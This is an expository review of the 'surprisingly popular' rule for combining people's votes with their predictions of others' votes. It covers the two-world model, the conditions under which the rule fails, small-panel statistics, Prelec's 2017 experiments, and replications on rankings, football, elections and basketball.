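Honest answers earn higher expected scores because people's own evidence affects what they expect of others. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital has reason to think that others know it too, and that people who don't know it will underestimate how many do. With the Philadelphia numbers, if everyone else is honest and the score uses natural logarithms and the simple average of the predictions, a no voter can expect 0.28 for answering no and −0.14 for answering yes. A yes voter can expect 0.01 for answering yes and −0.58 for answering no.

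The yes voters are honest but wrong. The scheme rewards people for reporting their beliefs, and the winning answer can be taken as true only under the further assumptions of the two-world model. Answering honestly is the best policy only if other people do the same, and the original scheme relies on a large group. Chen and colleagues list several later versions for small groups. Other researchers used one of these to find capable small-business owners by asking their peers. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) builds on the surprisingly popular rule to design a truthful vote for people who also care which option wins.

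### What happens when the assumptions fail

The most demanding assumption is that graders understand how others will vote. By the formula in the proof, the correct answer's vote share exceeds its average predicted share by (1 − *c*)(*v* − *w*), where *c* is now the panel's average probability for that answer. This margin is 14 percentage points on the Philadelphia question and 25 on the Columbia question. If errors in the graders' predictions raise that average by more than the margin, the rule chooses the wrong answer.

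Graders who overestimate how many others will agree with them can cause a false reversal. Suppose two thirds of a panel answer a question correctly, consider it elementary, and predict that 90% of the panel will give the same answer. The other third predict that 60% will give that answer. The average prediction is 80%, but the actual share is 67%, so the rule overturns a correct majority. Underestimating agreement can protect a misconception. Graders who believe they have noticed a subtle point that most others will miss will predict a low share for their answer. If most of the panel believes the same false point, the wrong answer will be surprisingly popular and the rule will keep it.

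Graders who find the prediction task too hard may enter 50%. Prelec and colleagues note that this moves the rule's answer towards the majority's. On the Philadelphia question, the rule would give the wrong answer if more than about 46% of graders, drawn equally from both camps, entered 50%.

Chen and colleagues proved that their own procedure can still work when individual errors are large, if those errors mostly cancel out. With two possible answers, the graders' average errors about the two worlds must add up to less than the gap between the panel's average beliefs in those worlds. On the Philadelphia question that gap is again 14 points. But the proof also requires that a grader's error be unrelated to which answer the grader favours. Graders who assume others think as they do would violate this condition, however large the panel.

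The second step of the two-answer proof does not need a fully common prior. Graders can disagree about which world is more likely, provided they agree on how people would vote in each. But the first step relies on the prior to show that an answer gets more votes when it is correct than when it is wrong. This may not hold if many graders misread the evidence, so that facts supporting yes lead them to vote no. Some later methods depend on the common prior throughout. Libgober's *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* shows how to reconstruct the prior and the evidence by regressing people's beliefs about others on their beliefs about the answer, but only if all those beliefs come from one prior.

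The model also assumes that graders' evidence is independent once the correct answer is fixed. A common source that everyone knows about does no harm, because it belongs to the prior and graders allow for it in their predictions. A hidden common source can make the rule favour a wrong answer. If half of a panel learned from a textbook with a misprint, and nobody realises how many used it, the misprinted answer may get more votes than anyone predicted, just as an informed minority's answer does. Chen and colleagues allow for some dependence between graders, but warn that their assumption would not suit a political question on which everybody draws on the same few unreliable news sources.

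Even perfect predictions cannot supply evidence that the panel lacks. If no grader has reason to doubt the common view, there is no informed minority to find. Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule selects the answer best supported by the available evidence, which may be false. They suggest wording some questions to reflect this, for example by asking whether a large rise in global temperature is more likely than not "given current evidence".

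### Small panels and worst cases

The theorems describe infinite panels. In a small one, the vote may by chance fall on the wrong side of the prediction. With the Philadelphia numbers, the surprisingly popular rule amounts to accepting yes only if more than 5/6 of the panel votes for it, instead of more than half. Since each grader votes yes with probability 2/3, the binomial distribution gives the chance that each method correctly returns no:

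| Graders | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 70% |
| 11 | 12% | 92% |
| 25 | 4% | 95% |

These figures assume flawless predictions, so we should expect a real panel facing this question to do no better. But they show that the rule does not need thousands of graders when the two worlds differ this much.

Prelec and colleagues also simulated ideal graders on questions with randomly chosen priors and coins. Individuals were right 75% of the time and majority votes 86%, while the surprisingly popular rule was almost infallible in large panels. But there were few wrong majorities to correct, so with 50 questions and 30 graders, the rule had a statistically significant advantage in only 39% of the simulated studies. A real experiment of that size could easily miss the advantage.

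Other researchers have asked what a method can guarantee if an opponent chooses the prior and the evidence to make it fail. They measure the method's *regret*, which is how much worse it does than an observer who knows the model and sees everyone's evidence. Arieli and colleagues studied forecasts of a yes-or-no event without meta-predictions, scored by squared error, where always saying 50% gives an error of 0.25. For two forecasters with independent evidence, they found a rule whose regret is never above 0.026. The rule takes the average of the two forecasts as its guess at the prior, then applies Bayes' rule. No rule can guarantee regret below 0.0225, and *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) reports that a 2025 algorithm achieves 0.0226.

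The guarantee gets worse as the panel grows. The lowest regret that any rule can guarantee approaches 0.25, which is no better than ignoring the forecasters and saying 50%. With so much evidence, the all-knowing observer learns the truth, while someone who sees only the forecasts faces the same ambiguity as in the Philadelphia and Columbia ballots. Arieli and colleagues prove this by linking many such pairs of situations in a chain, so that almost every set of forecasts fits two opposite answers. However, their formula for the minimum regret is close to zero at 1,000 forecasters and reaches only about 0.16 at 10,000, so it is not useful for a panel of 25. The case an opponent would choose may also be rare in practice.

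Meta-predictions remove this ambiguity in large panels but help much less when there are only two graders. Pan, Chen and Kong (2023), in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, considered two graders who each recommend yes or no and predict the other's recommendation. Without restrictions on how the graders' evidence is related, no method can guarantee a regret (the loss in the probability of being right) below 0.5, and always following the first grader does as well as any other method.

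If two graders' evidence is independent, a method that must give a definite verdict can lower its worst-case regret from 0.5 to 1/3 by following the grader who better predicts the other. But tossing a coin whenever the graders disagree guarantees a regret of at most 0.25 without predictions, and no method that uses predictions can guarantee less. For two equally informed graders whose recommendations always reveal their evidence, predictions lower the guaranteed regret only from 0.1716 to 0.1673.

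Asking a small panel more questions of the same kind does not remove the problem either. Chen and colleagues describe two graders, one who gives yes a probability of 2/3 and one who gives it 1/3, and each correctly predicts the other's figure. An observer who saw all their evidence would put yes at 50% under one model of that evidence, but would know that yes was wrong under another. Even if the developer also asked what each grader thinks the other thinks about these predictions, and so on for any fixed number of rounds, the answers would still fit both models in some cases.

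## The first experiments with the surprisingly popular rule

The proofs describe ideal graders, who know exactly how other people's votes depend on the truth. In their 2017 paper, Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule with real people, using seven sets of two-way judgments for which they knew the correct answers. In every set, people gave their own answer and predicted how the others in their group would answer.

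| Data set | Graders | Questions | Confidence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals, MIT class | 51 MBA students | 50 | No |
| State capitals, Princeton | 32 students | 50 | No |
| State capitals, MIT laboratory | 33 people from MIT | 50 | Yes |
| Trivia | 39 online workers | 80 | Yes |
| Skin lesions | 25 dermatologists | 80 | Yes |
| Art prices, students | 20 MIT graduate students | 90 | No |
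| Art prices, professionals | 20 people, mostly gallery managers | 90 | No |

The statements about capitals all had the form "Birmingham is the capital of Alabama", and each named the state's most populous city. The trivia statements came from an online quiz site, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged them true or false. The dermatologists judged from images whether skin lesions were benign or malignant, and biopsies had already established the correct diagnoses. In the art studies, people chose one of four price ranges for each 20th-century work, and the researchers converted each choice to above or below $30,000.

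The seven sets add up to 490 questions, but only 300 are different, because three groups judged the same 50 capitals and two groups priced the same 90 artworks.

### Two sets of headline figures

Across all 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than the majority vote. This is a net reduction, so some of the rule's errors may have been false reversals, in which it overturned a correct majority.

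Only three of the data sets included confidence ratings, so Prelec and colleagues used those three to compare the rule with the two confidence rules. On these questions, its advantage over the majority vote was larger:

| Compared with | Questions | Reduction in errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | All 490 | 21.3% | below 0.0005 |
| Majority vote | Those with confidence ratings | 35.8% | below 0.001 |
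| Confidence-weighted vote | Those with confidence ratings | 24.2% | 0.011 |
| Maximum-confidence rule | Those with confidence ratings | 22.2% | below 0.13 |

The p-values come from a test that uses only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. Each p-value is the probability that these questions would split between the methods at least as unevenly as they did if neither method were better. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, the advantage over the maximum-confidence rule is not statistically significant.

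Prelec and colleagues report 290 questions with confidence ratings, but the three data sets contain only 210. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, a companion paper by two of the same researchers, also gives 210, so 290 is probably a mistake.

For every 100 errors the majority vote made on these questions, the confidence-weighted vote made about 85, the maximum-confidence rule about 83 and the surprisingly popular rule about 64. Using confidence therefore helped somewhat on these mixed sets of questions, although in Koriat's experiments confidence favoured the wrong answer on questions that most people got wrong.

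Some press accounts combined figures from the two sets of questions. MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* put the 21.3% reduction beside the 24.2% and 22.2% reductions, as if all three covered every subject. A reader who compared them would conclude that both confidence rules made more errors than the majority vote, when they made fewer. Scientific American wrote that the rule reduced errors by between 21% and 35% "in all cases", but the reductions for individual subjects varied more widely.

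### Capitals and trivia

The rule made 48% fewer errors than the majority on the state capitals, but only 14% fewer on the trivia statements. Prelec and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the workers' predictions. On 81% of the trivia statements, the average predicted vote was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies.

With predictions so close to an even split, the rule can reverse only small majorities. It reverses a majority only if the majority's actual share is smaller than its predicted share. When the prediction is no higher than 60%, the rule can't reverse a majority of 60% or more. On most of the trivia statements, it could therefore reverse only majorities of 20 to 23 of the 39 workers. In a pilot test, 90% of people wrongly accepted the statement that Japan has the world's highest life expectancy. The rule could reverse a majority that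 large only if the workers predicted that more than 90% of the group would accept the statement.

We can use people's predictions to work out how large a share of the vote an answer needed. Let *a* be the share that people who answered "true" predicted for "true", and let *b* be the share that people who answered "false" predicted for it. If a fraction *v* of the group answers "true", the average prediction is *va* + (1 − *v*)*b*. The rule chooses "true" when *v* is larger than this, which means when

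$$v>\frac{b}{1-a+b}$$

Prelec and colleagues report *a* and *b* for each subject, averaged over all the questions. Putting them into the formula gives the last column of this table:

| Subject | Answer | Share predicted by people who gave it | Share predicted by the others | Share needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | True | 73% | 49% | 64% |
| Trivia | True | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| Skin lesions | Malignant | 79% | 34% | 62% |
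| Art, students | Over $30,000 | 46% | 22% | 29% |
| Art, professionals | Over $30,000 | 53% | 14% | 23% |

On the capitals, people who answered "false" expected about half of the group to disagree with them. This raised the share that "true" needed to win to 64%, which helped to rule out "true" answers based only on a city's fame. On the trivia statements, "true" needed 52%, almost the same as in a majority vote. These figures show only the general tendency, because the required share varied from question to question.

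The companion paper offers some support for this account of the capitals. It presents a statistical model that estimates, for each question, how likely "true" seemed before people considered their private evidence. These estimates correlated at about 0.5 with how often the city and its state appeared together in web searches. Without the predictions, the model gave almost the same answers as the majority. With them, it made 27% fewer errors than the majority vote across the 490 questions, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the surprisingly popular rule.

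The reason the online workers predicted so cautiously is less clear. They received a flat $5 and took an average of 17 seconds to answer a question, rate their confidence and predict the vote. The Princeton and MIT laboratory groups could earn bonuses for accurate predictions. But the MBA students received no payment, and neither the dermatologists nor the art graders were paid for predicting well, so money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Perhaps the workers had less idea what other people in an anonymous online group would know.

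Prelec and colleagues suggested some ways to get better predictions but had not yet tested them. Researchers could reward accuracy, describe the group to its members and encourage people to consider whether they are in the minority. They might also avoid asking for confidence ratings first, because people who have just said they are 90% sure may predict that 90% of the group will agree.

### Why the rule helped with art prices

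Only 30 of the 90 artworks cost more than $30,000, so someone who called every work cheap would be right two thirds of the time without knowing anything about art. Prelec and colleagues therefore also compared the methods by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the truth and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Calling every work cheap would score 0. The surprisingly popular rule had the highest kappa in all seven data sets.

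Both the students and the professionals chose low prices too often. Leaning toward a low price is sensible for one person pricing an unfamiliar work, because most art is not expensive. Voting makes the bias worse, because everyone relies on the same general knowledge that expensive works are rare, and the vote counts it again for each person. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but their majority vote did so only 10% of the time.

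The rule corrected this bias by reducing the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%. The threshold fell because professionals who thought a work was cheap predicted that only 14% of their colleagues would call it expensive, so a 30% vote was higher than they expected.

Suppose that each of 20 professionals independently has a 30% chance of recognizing an expensive work. More than half of them would recognize it less than 2% of the time, but more than a quarter would 58% of the time. If each has only a 10% chance of mistaking a cheap work for an expensive one, more than a quarter would make that mistake about 1% of the time. Lowering the requirement from more than half to more than a quarter would therefore recover many expensive works while misclassifying few cheap ones.

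This works only if people can tell expensive works from cheap ones to some extent. The judgments of 14 of the 20 professionals were statistically significantly related to the actual price, compared with those of 5 of the 20 students. In each group, the rule distinguished prices about as well as the best individuals did, and it removed the bias towards low prices.

But the art result does not show that the rule can identify the one question in a set that the majority gets wrong. The graders' bias was in the same direction throughout, so lowering the share of votes required for every artwork might have achieved much of the gain. A researcher with known prices for a few artworks could choose a suitable cutoff without asking graders for predictions. The rule's advantage is that it produced a suitable cutoff without any known prices.

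The statements about capitals also had a common bias, because they all named the state's largest city. The companion paper tests a different method, which uses only votes and estimates how inclined each person is to answer "true". This method performed well on the original data. The researchers then reversed the wording of half the questions in the data, turning each "true" into a "false", so that the bias no longer ran in one direction. The method's kappa fell to about 0 on both art sets and on two of the three sets of capitals. The surprisingly popular rule would give equivalent answers after this change, because it treats each question separately and the predictions reverse along with the votes.

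### Skin lesions and specialists

The dermatologists, who had an average of 10.5 years of experience, are the closest of the seven groups to a panel of trained specialists working in their own field. The surprisingly popular rule again had the highest kappa, but Scientific American reports that its advantage was not statistically significant. The magazine suggests this was because the dermatologists were all experts, so their knowledge varied too little. If everyone on a panel has learned much the same things, the rule may have no informed minority to find.

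Their predictions fit that explanation. Dermatologists who diagnosed a lesion as malignant expected 79% of their colleagues to agree, and those who diagnosed it as benign expected 66% to agree. On average, neither group expected to be in the minority, but someone who notices a sign that most colleagues miss should expect to be. The dermatologists' predictions also followed their own opinions closely. The correlation between their estimated likelihood of malignancy and the share of colleagues they expected to diagnose it was 0.87, compared with 0.64 for the capitals and 0.48 for the trivia. Even ideal graders' predictions would show some correlation with their opinions, but predictions that merely repeat a person's own opinion add little information that the rule can use.

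The panels were also small. One group of 12 dermatologists saw 40 benign lesions and 20 malignant ones, and another group of 13 saw 20 benign lesions and 40 malignant ones. Since there were 80 images in all, 40 must have been seen by both groups, and the other 40 received only 12 or 13 judgments each. In a group of 12, one person's vote changes the percentage choosing an answer by about 8 points.

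Given the predictions, "malignant" needed about 62% of the votes on average to win. Requiring more than a simple majority makes sense if doctors tend to vote "malignant" out of caution. McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, imagines a tumour that 65% of doctors would call malignant if it were benign, and 90% if it were malignant. A 65% vote for "malignant" would then be evidence that the tumour is benign. But doctors may be cautious because missing a cancer is worse than investigating a harmless lesion, and Prelec and colleagues' error counts weight the two mistakes equally. A clinic that adopted the rule to reduce its total errors could therefore miss more cancers.

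The lesion results give little reason to expect a large improvement from the rule when specialists have similar training, but they do not rule one out. The rule can still help with professionals, as it did with the gallery managers, whose ability to judge prices varied more.

### Small studies and selected questions

Each study in the simulations described earlier had 50 questions and 30 graders. Majorities of ideal graders were already right 86% of the time, so only 39% of the studies found a significant advantage for the surprisingly popular rule. None found a significant advantage for the majority vote.

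Those graders made perfect predictions, which real graders do not, so a real study of the same size would probably have less chance of detecting an advantage. The dermatology study had 80 questions and at most 25 graders for each, so its lack of a significant result is only weak evidence against the rule.

The strong result over all 490 questions has a different weakness. The statistical test treats each question as independent evidence, but the questions share panels, subjects and sometimes wording. If one group of students is good at predicting how others will respond to a famous city, the rule may benefit on dozens of statements about capitals. The result makes it likely that the rule really did better on these data sets, but it gives much less assurance about new subjects or groups. All three groups that judged the capitals came from MIT or Princeton.

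Prelec and colleagues used pilot tests to match each trivia statement that most people got wrong with one that a similar majority got right. For example, they paired a statement that 30% of people judged correctly with one that 70% judged correctly. As a result, the pilot majority was wrong on 39 of the 80 statements, right on 39 and tied on two. This is a useful way to test a method on misleading questions, because the size of the majority doesn't indicate whether it is right. In the simulations, by contrast, majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time, and majorities of 55% did little better than chance.

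An ordinary quiz would probably contain far fewer wrong majorities. The rule would then have fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to overturn a correct answer, so the 14% reduction in errors on the trivia statements might shrink or even become an increase. The net error figures do not show which would happen because they combine the errors the rule corrected with the ones it introduced.

Prelec and colleagues also did not test the prediction-normalized vote, their version of the rule for questions with more than two answers. The art graders chose among four price ranges, but the experiments tested the rule only on whether a work was priced above or below $30,000.

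All the questions had known answers. Prelec told Scientific American that his strategy was to refine the method on such questions and then make a "leap of faith" to questions whose answers nobody can check. Michael Lee, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told the magazine he would like to see the rule tried on elections or sports matches. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues later tried it on football games and the 2018 US midterm elections.

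## Replications, forecasts and the conditions of failure

The 2017 experiments tested the surprisingly popular rule only on choices between two answers. Ranking is harder because four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and the prediction-normalized vote would require each person to predict what share of the panel will choose each order.

### Rankings and school science

In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues asked participants for less information. They broke each ranking into pairs of items and applied the two-answer rule to each pair. Instead of predicting percentages, participants named the item or order they thought would be most common, and the researchers converted these answers into percentages using two fixed numbers.

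In the paper's illustration, someone who ranks A above B but expects most people to rank B above A counts as predicting a 35% vote for A. Someone who ranks B above A and expects most people to agree counts as predicting 40% for A. If everyone expects B to lead, A needs just over 38% of the votes to win the comparison, instead of 50%.

In the experiment, 720 workers on Mechanical Turk compared countries by population, films by box-office takings and paintings by auction price. Each of the 60 questions had four items and received 20 responses in each of six formats. The formats asked people for either the top item or the full order. Some also asked for a prediction of the top item or the full order, and others asked for no prediction.

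Individual votes identified the top item about as often as random guessing would. Combining them with the predictions reduced the error considerably. When people gave full rankings for both their own view and their prediction, the method identified the top item more often than six standard voting rules did for countries and films, but not for paintings, the hardest subject. The standard rules drew on three times as many responses. The method recovered the full order more accurately than those rules in all three subjects.

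A panel with time for only one detailed question should probably use it for the prediction. People who named one item and predicted the whole order of other people's choices gave more useful answers than people who ranked all four items and predicted only the most common top choice. One likely reason is that when people predict a single item, the method enters a prediction of 50% for any pair that does not include it, which turns the surprisingly popular rule into an ordinary majority vote for those pairs.

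Hosseini and colleagues chose the method's two fixed numbers by trying 289 combinations on 15 questions with known answers, which gave it help that the standard rules lacked. The average errors they report cover all 60 questions, including those 15. The advantage is probably small, but a developer who wanted to use the method would need an answer key for at least a few questions, which the original rule does not require.

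Other researchers changed the rule itself because it can give better-informed people less influence. Under the original rule, a person who votes yes raises both the actual yes vote and the predicted yes vote that it must exceed. Suppose 90% of a panel would vote yes if yes were correct, and 60% if it were not. Someone who is 75% sure of yes predicts a yes vote of 82.5% and so adds 17.5 points to the gap between vote and prediction. Someone who is 95% sure predicts 88.5% and adds only 11.5 points.

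*Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (2022) replaces votes with probabilities. People state how likely an answer is and predict the average probability that others will give. Suppose that this average would be 75% if yes were correct and 55% if it were not. A person who is 75% sure of yes then predicts an average of 70% and adds the 5-point difference, while a person who is 95% sure predicts 74% and adds 21 points.

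The modified rule did better than the original on a set of 500 problems, and people who were more often right on similar problems contributed more to its verdicts. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) describes one such set of 500 true-or-false statements from American school worksheets. They ranged in difficulty from statements like "Omnivores only eat meat" to material from the last two years of high school. After the researchers excluded people who admitted cheating, 459 remained. Each judged 100 statements, so about 90 people judged each one.

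Chance is unlikely to explain results from panels of that size, but school science is much easier than expert-level questions. A method can also outperform the original rule without outperforming a majority vote. On easy statements, most people know the answer, so a majority vote makes few errors that a better method could correct.

### A model that gives a probability

The surprisingly popular rule picks the same answer whether that answer's vote share exceeds the prediction by two percentage points or by thirty. McCoy and Prelec's statistical model gives a probability instead, and it made 27% fewer errors than the majority on the 2017 data.

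For each question, the model has several unknowns: how likely yes seemed before people considered their private evidence, what share of people would receive evidence for yes if yes were correct, what share would receive it if no were correct, and how much random error people's answers contain. A computer draws tens of thousands of combinations of these unknowns, mostly ones that would plausibly have produced the actual votes and predictions. The probability of yes is the share of draws in which yes is correct.

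As in the two-world model, evidence for an answer must be more common when the answer is correct than when it is wrong, but it does not have to reach most people, so the method can select a minority's answer.

*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* reports that these probabilities had a lower average squared error than the rule's verdicts in all seven data sets. Part of that advantage comes from the measure, which penalizes errors made with certainty more than errors made with less confidence. But the probabilities also show which questions are doubtful, and a developer could send those to a specialist. Adding people's confidence ratings to the model made little difference.

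A second version of the model estimates each person's expertise from a whole set of questions. It was more accurate than the single-question version, though the improvement was small except on two of the three sets of state capitals. The model estimated expertise without access to the correct answers, and its estimates correlated at 0.79 with the 220 participants' actual accuracy.

McCoy and Prelec did not allow anyone's expertise to be negative, because the model could then classify an informed minority as people who are reliably drawn to the wrong evidence, and choose the majority's answer. But the restriction also prevents the model from representing the minorities who really are reliably wrong.

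The published version, *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom*, presents the model as overcoming several of the rule's limitations. But the 2017 results come from the same seven data sets as the first tests of the rule, so they do not show that the model works on new people or new subjects.

### Football, elections and basketball

Michael Lee and two colleagues tested the rule on American football in *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games* (2018), which covered the 256 games of the 2017 season. They recruited 100 people through Mechanical Turk and formed the panel from those who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about the NFL. They reported that the rule picked 174 winners and did better than every alternative.

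A check found that the code behind that result had used the wrong predictions and confidence ratings in some analyses. Lee, Danileiko and Vi lowered the score to 170 in *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”*. This put the rule slightly below both the most common pick of the same participants and the most common pick of 94 media experts, though it still beat 69 of those experts individually.

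The corrigendum also reports how often the methods were right on the same games, which provides rare data on false reversals. The rule was right on 41 of the 88 games that the participants' majority got wrong and wrong on 39 of the 168 that the majority got right, a net gain of only two correct picks.

These counts call for some caution. They give the majority 168 correct picks, two fewer than the rule, although the text ranks the majority higher. Ties could explain this if the counts treat them as errors, since half credit for five ties would put the majority ahead. It is more puzzling that the confidence-weighted vote differs from the majority on 81 games, which is a lot for two votes by the same people. The counts may use the majority of all the participants rather than of the self-rated experts. Comparing the rule with the confidence-weighted vote avoids this problem, and the result is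 just as close. The two disagreed on 23 games, and the rule was right on 12 of them.

Two games show the rule overturning a majority. When the Seattle Seahawks played the Philadelphia Eagles, 42% of the panel picked the Seahawks, while the panel's average prediction of that share was 34%. Most who picked the Seahawks expected to be outnumbered. The rule selected the Seahawks, who won, while the confidence-weighted vote selected the Eagles. When the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22% picked the Browns, compared with a predicted 20%. The rule selected the Browns, who lost.

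The Browns game also points to a difference between facts and forecasts. In the two-world model, the vote for an answer can settle at only two levels, one if the answer is true and one if it is false, so any vote above the predicted level means the answer is true. But a team's chance of winning can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If 22% of people picked the Browns when the expected share was 20%, that may mean only that the team was slightly better than its reputation, and it could still have been much more likely to lose than to win.

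Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three more studies and published their analysis plans in advance. In the first, psychology students predicted 216 football games from the 2018 season, with 121 to 161 taking part each week. In the second, 309 Mechanical Turk workers predicted 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections, five days before the vote. In the third, 111 people recruited from online basketball and betting forums and a sport psychology course predicted 465 professional basketball games.

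Participants also took a quiz on the subject. For football, the researchers treated roughly the top fifth of scorers as experts. They planned to do the same for the elections, but 116 people answered all 14 questions correctly, so they counted all 116 as experts. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Its last column is for FiveThirtyEight, a website that makes statistical forecasts.

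| Group | Average person | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | Surprisingly popular rule | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 52.8 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 | 62.0 |
| Football, high scorers | 54.9 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| Elections, all workers | 60.8 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 86.4 |
| Elections, self-rated experts | 68.2 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 71.8 | 86.4 |
| Elections, perfect scorers | 67.0 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 82.7 | 86.4 |
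| Basketball, all participants | 61.8 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 68.2 |

The rule did best among people who had shown they knew the subject. The basketball group qualifies because its members averaged 12.6 correct answers out of 19 on a quiz where other students and Mechanical Turk workers averaged fewer than 4. In these three groups combined, the rule predicted 534 of 791 events correctly. The majority vote and the confidence-weighted vote each scored 521.5, counting ties as half.

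A lead of 12.5 events is small. If the rule and the majority disagreed on 100 of the 791 events, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 12 in either direction about a quarter of the time. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. In the unselected groups of football students and election workers, the rule scored 199 out of 326, below the majority vote (203.5) and the confidence-weighted vote (207.5).

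Knowledge may not be the only reason for the pattern. The basketball participants could win a weekly $10 gift card for predicting other people's picks well, while the football students and election workers had no such incentive. Self-rated expertise also seems to be a poor substitute for a quiz score, since the rule predicted 79 races correctly with the self-rated experts and 91 with the perfect scorers. But each person predicted 25 of the 110 races, so the 32 self-rated experts supplied about seven predictions per race, compared with about 26 from the perfect scorers. The smaller panel could explain some of the difference.

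FiveThirtyEight did better than the rule in every group. But in the 2017 football season, the rule got 170 picks right, compared with 162 for a statistical method based on the teams' past results. One season is too short to show which of those two is better.

None of these studies tested people's professional knowledge. Lee and colleagues suggest a study that would come closer, in which the media experts would predict one another's picks before seeing them.

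### When the rule fails

Rutchick and colleagues explain the rule with a question about whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Reno is west, but most people say east, because most of Nevada is east of most of California. Suppose that 30% of a panel answers "west" and predicts that 15% will agree, while the other 70% predicts that 10% will answer "west". The average prediction is 11.5%, well below the actual 30%, so the rule selects "west".

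The votes can stay exactly the same and the rule can still fail if the predictions change:

| Situation | Predicted by those who answer "west" | Predicted by those who answer "east" | Average prediction for "west" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15% | 10% | 11.5% | West |
| Minority thinks its knowledge is common | 90% | 10% | 34% | East |
| Majority overestimates the minority | 15% | 40% | 32.5% | East |
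| Half of each group enters 50% | 32.5% | 30% | 30.75% | East |

In the second row, the minority is informed but doesn't realize it is a minority. Specialists may make this mistake when they forget how few people know what they know. The rule fails here only if the people who answer "west" expect more than about 77% of the panel to agree with them. This limit is lower when the majority is unsure of itself, falling to about 42% if the people who answer "east" predict 25% for "west". The Seahawks' supporters helped the rule because they expected most people to pick the Eagles.

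The last row shows that predictions of 50% are harmful even when they come equally from both sides. The cautious predictions on the 2017 trivia statements had much the same effect.

Good predictions can't help if nobody on the panel knows the answer. The football students picked the winner 52.8% of the time on average, hardly better than tossing a coin, and the surprisingly popular rule did worse than the average student. When Martinie and colleagues reanalysed forecasts of college basketball games, two methods that use meta-predictions did not differ significantly from a simple average, and the researchers suggest that the crowd contained no experts. They did not test the surprisingly popular rule on those games, but the same lack of knowledge would have limited it.

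Blaming a poor result on a lack of experts is risky when the result is the only evidence that experts were lacking, because any failure could be excused this way. Rutchick and colleagues' quizzes are more useful because they measured knowledge separately from the forecasts.

A small panel can be enough. With the original Reno predictions, "west" wins if it gets more than 10.5% of the votes. If each person independently has a 30% chance of knowing the answer, a panel of 10 will reach the required two votes about 85% of the time, and a panel of 25 will reach the required three about 99% of the time.

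The same panel is much less reliable when the margin is thin, as it was for the Browns. Suppose the average prediction for an answer is 20% and the panel has 25 members, so the answer needs at least six votes to exceed the prediction. If 22% of the wider population supports the answer, it will get those votes 48% of the time. If only 18% supports it, it will get them 29% of the time. When support is this close to the prediction, the panel's verdict is weak evidence of whether support is above or below it. A developer could require a wider margin before overturning a majority, but would then miss some correct minority answers.

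The hardest case is a minority that is wrong and knows it is outnumbered. For example, 30% of a panel of doctors might still believe in a treatment that later trials discredited. They predict that 15% of the panel will agree with them, while the other doctors predict 10%. These votes and predictions are the same as in the Reno example, so the rule selects the discredited treatment.

The two-world model excludes this case by assuming that everyone knows how common each belief would be if it were false. The doctors in the majority would then expect 30% of their colleagues to hold the old belief, so it would not be more popular than predicted. In practice, the rule is more reliable when an error is notorious, because people can estimate its popularity, than when it survives unnoticed in part of a profession. A larger panel or a wider margin would not expose the mistake. A developer would need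 other evidence about who is likely to be right to distinguish the doctors who hold the old belief from the people who know where Reno is.

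## Experiments on whether predicting others well marks an expert

The surprisingly popular rule averages everyone's predictions of the vote and ignores who predicted well, which may waste useful information. Someone who knows that Reno is west of Los Angeles, and why most people think it is east, can foresee how the vote will go, but someone who makes the common mistake has less reason to expect disagreement. If this is generally true, a developer could look for the informed minority among the graders who predict the vote most accurately, without an answer key.

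The two-world model supports the idea, because its ideal graders predict the vote more accurately the closer they are to the truth. On the Philadelphia question, the no voters, who are right, predict a yes vote of 71%, while the yes voters predict 86%. The actual yes vote is 67%.

An expert may predict other graders' votes poorly, because people who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it, a bias called the *curse of knowledge*. For example, a tax specialist who learned a rule twenty years ago may assume that every grader on the panel knows it too, and so mispredict the vote even though her own verdict is right.

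A mild form of this bias does no harm. On the Philadelphia question, the yes voters' prediction is off by 19 percentage points. Only 33% of the panel answers no, so the no voters remain the better predictors unless they expect more than 52% to share their answer. The surprisingly popular rule fails only if they expect more than 71% to do so. In this example, when experts forget how little others know, trusting whichever side predicts better is therefore riskier than using the surprisingly popular rule.

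### Tests on capitals and school science

*The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) turns the claim into a rule for judging true-or-false statements. Each person states the probability that the statement is true and estimates the average probability that the others will give. The analyst splits the panel into those who lean towards "true" and those who lean towards "false", then averages the estimates within each group. The analyst accepts the answer of the group whose average estimate is closer to the panel's actual average probability.

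In their example, four of six people lean towards "true" and expect an average of 75%. The other two lean towards "false" and expect 55%. The actual average is 60%, so the rule chooses "false", although both the majority and the average probability favour "true". If the developer wants a probability instead of a verdict, the rule uses the average probability from the group whose answer it chose, which is 25% here.

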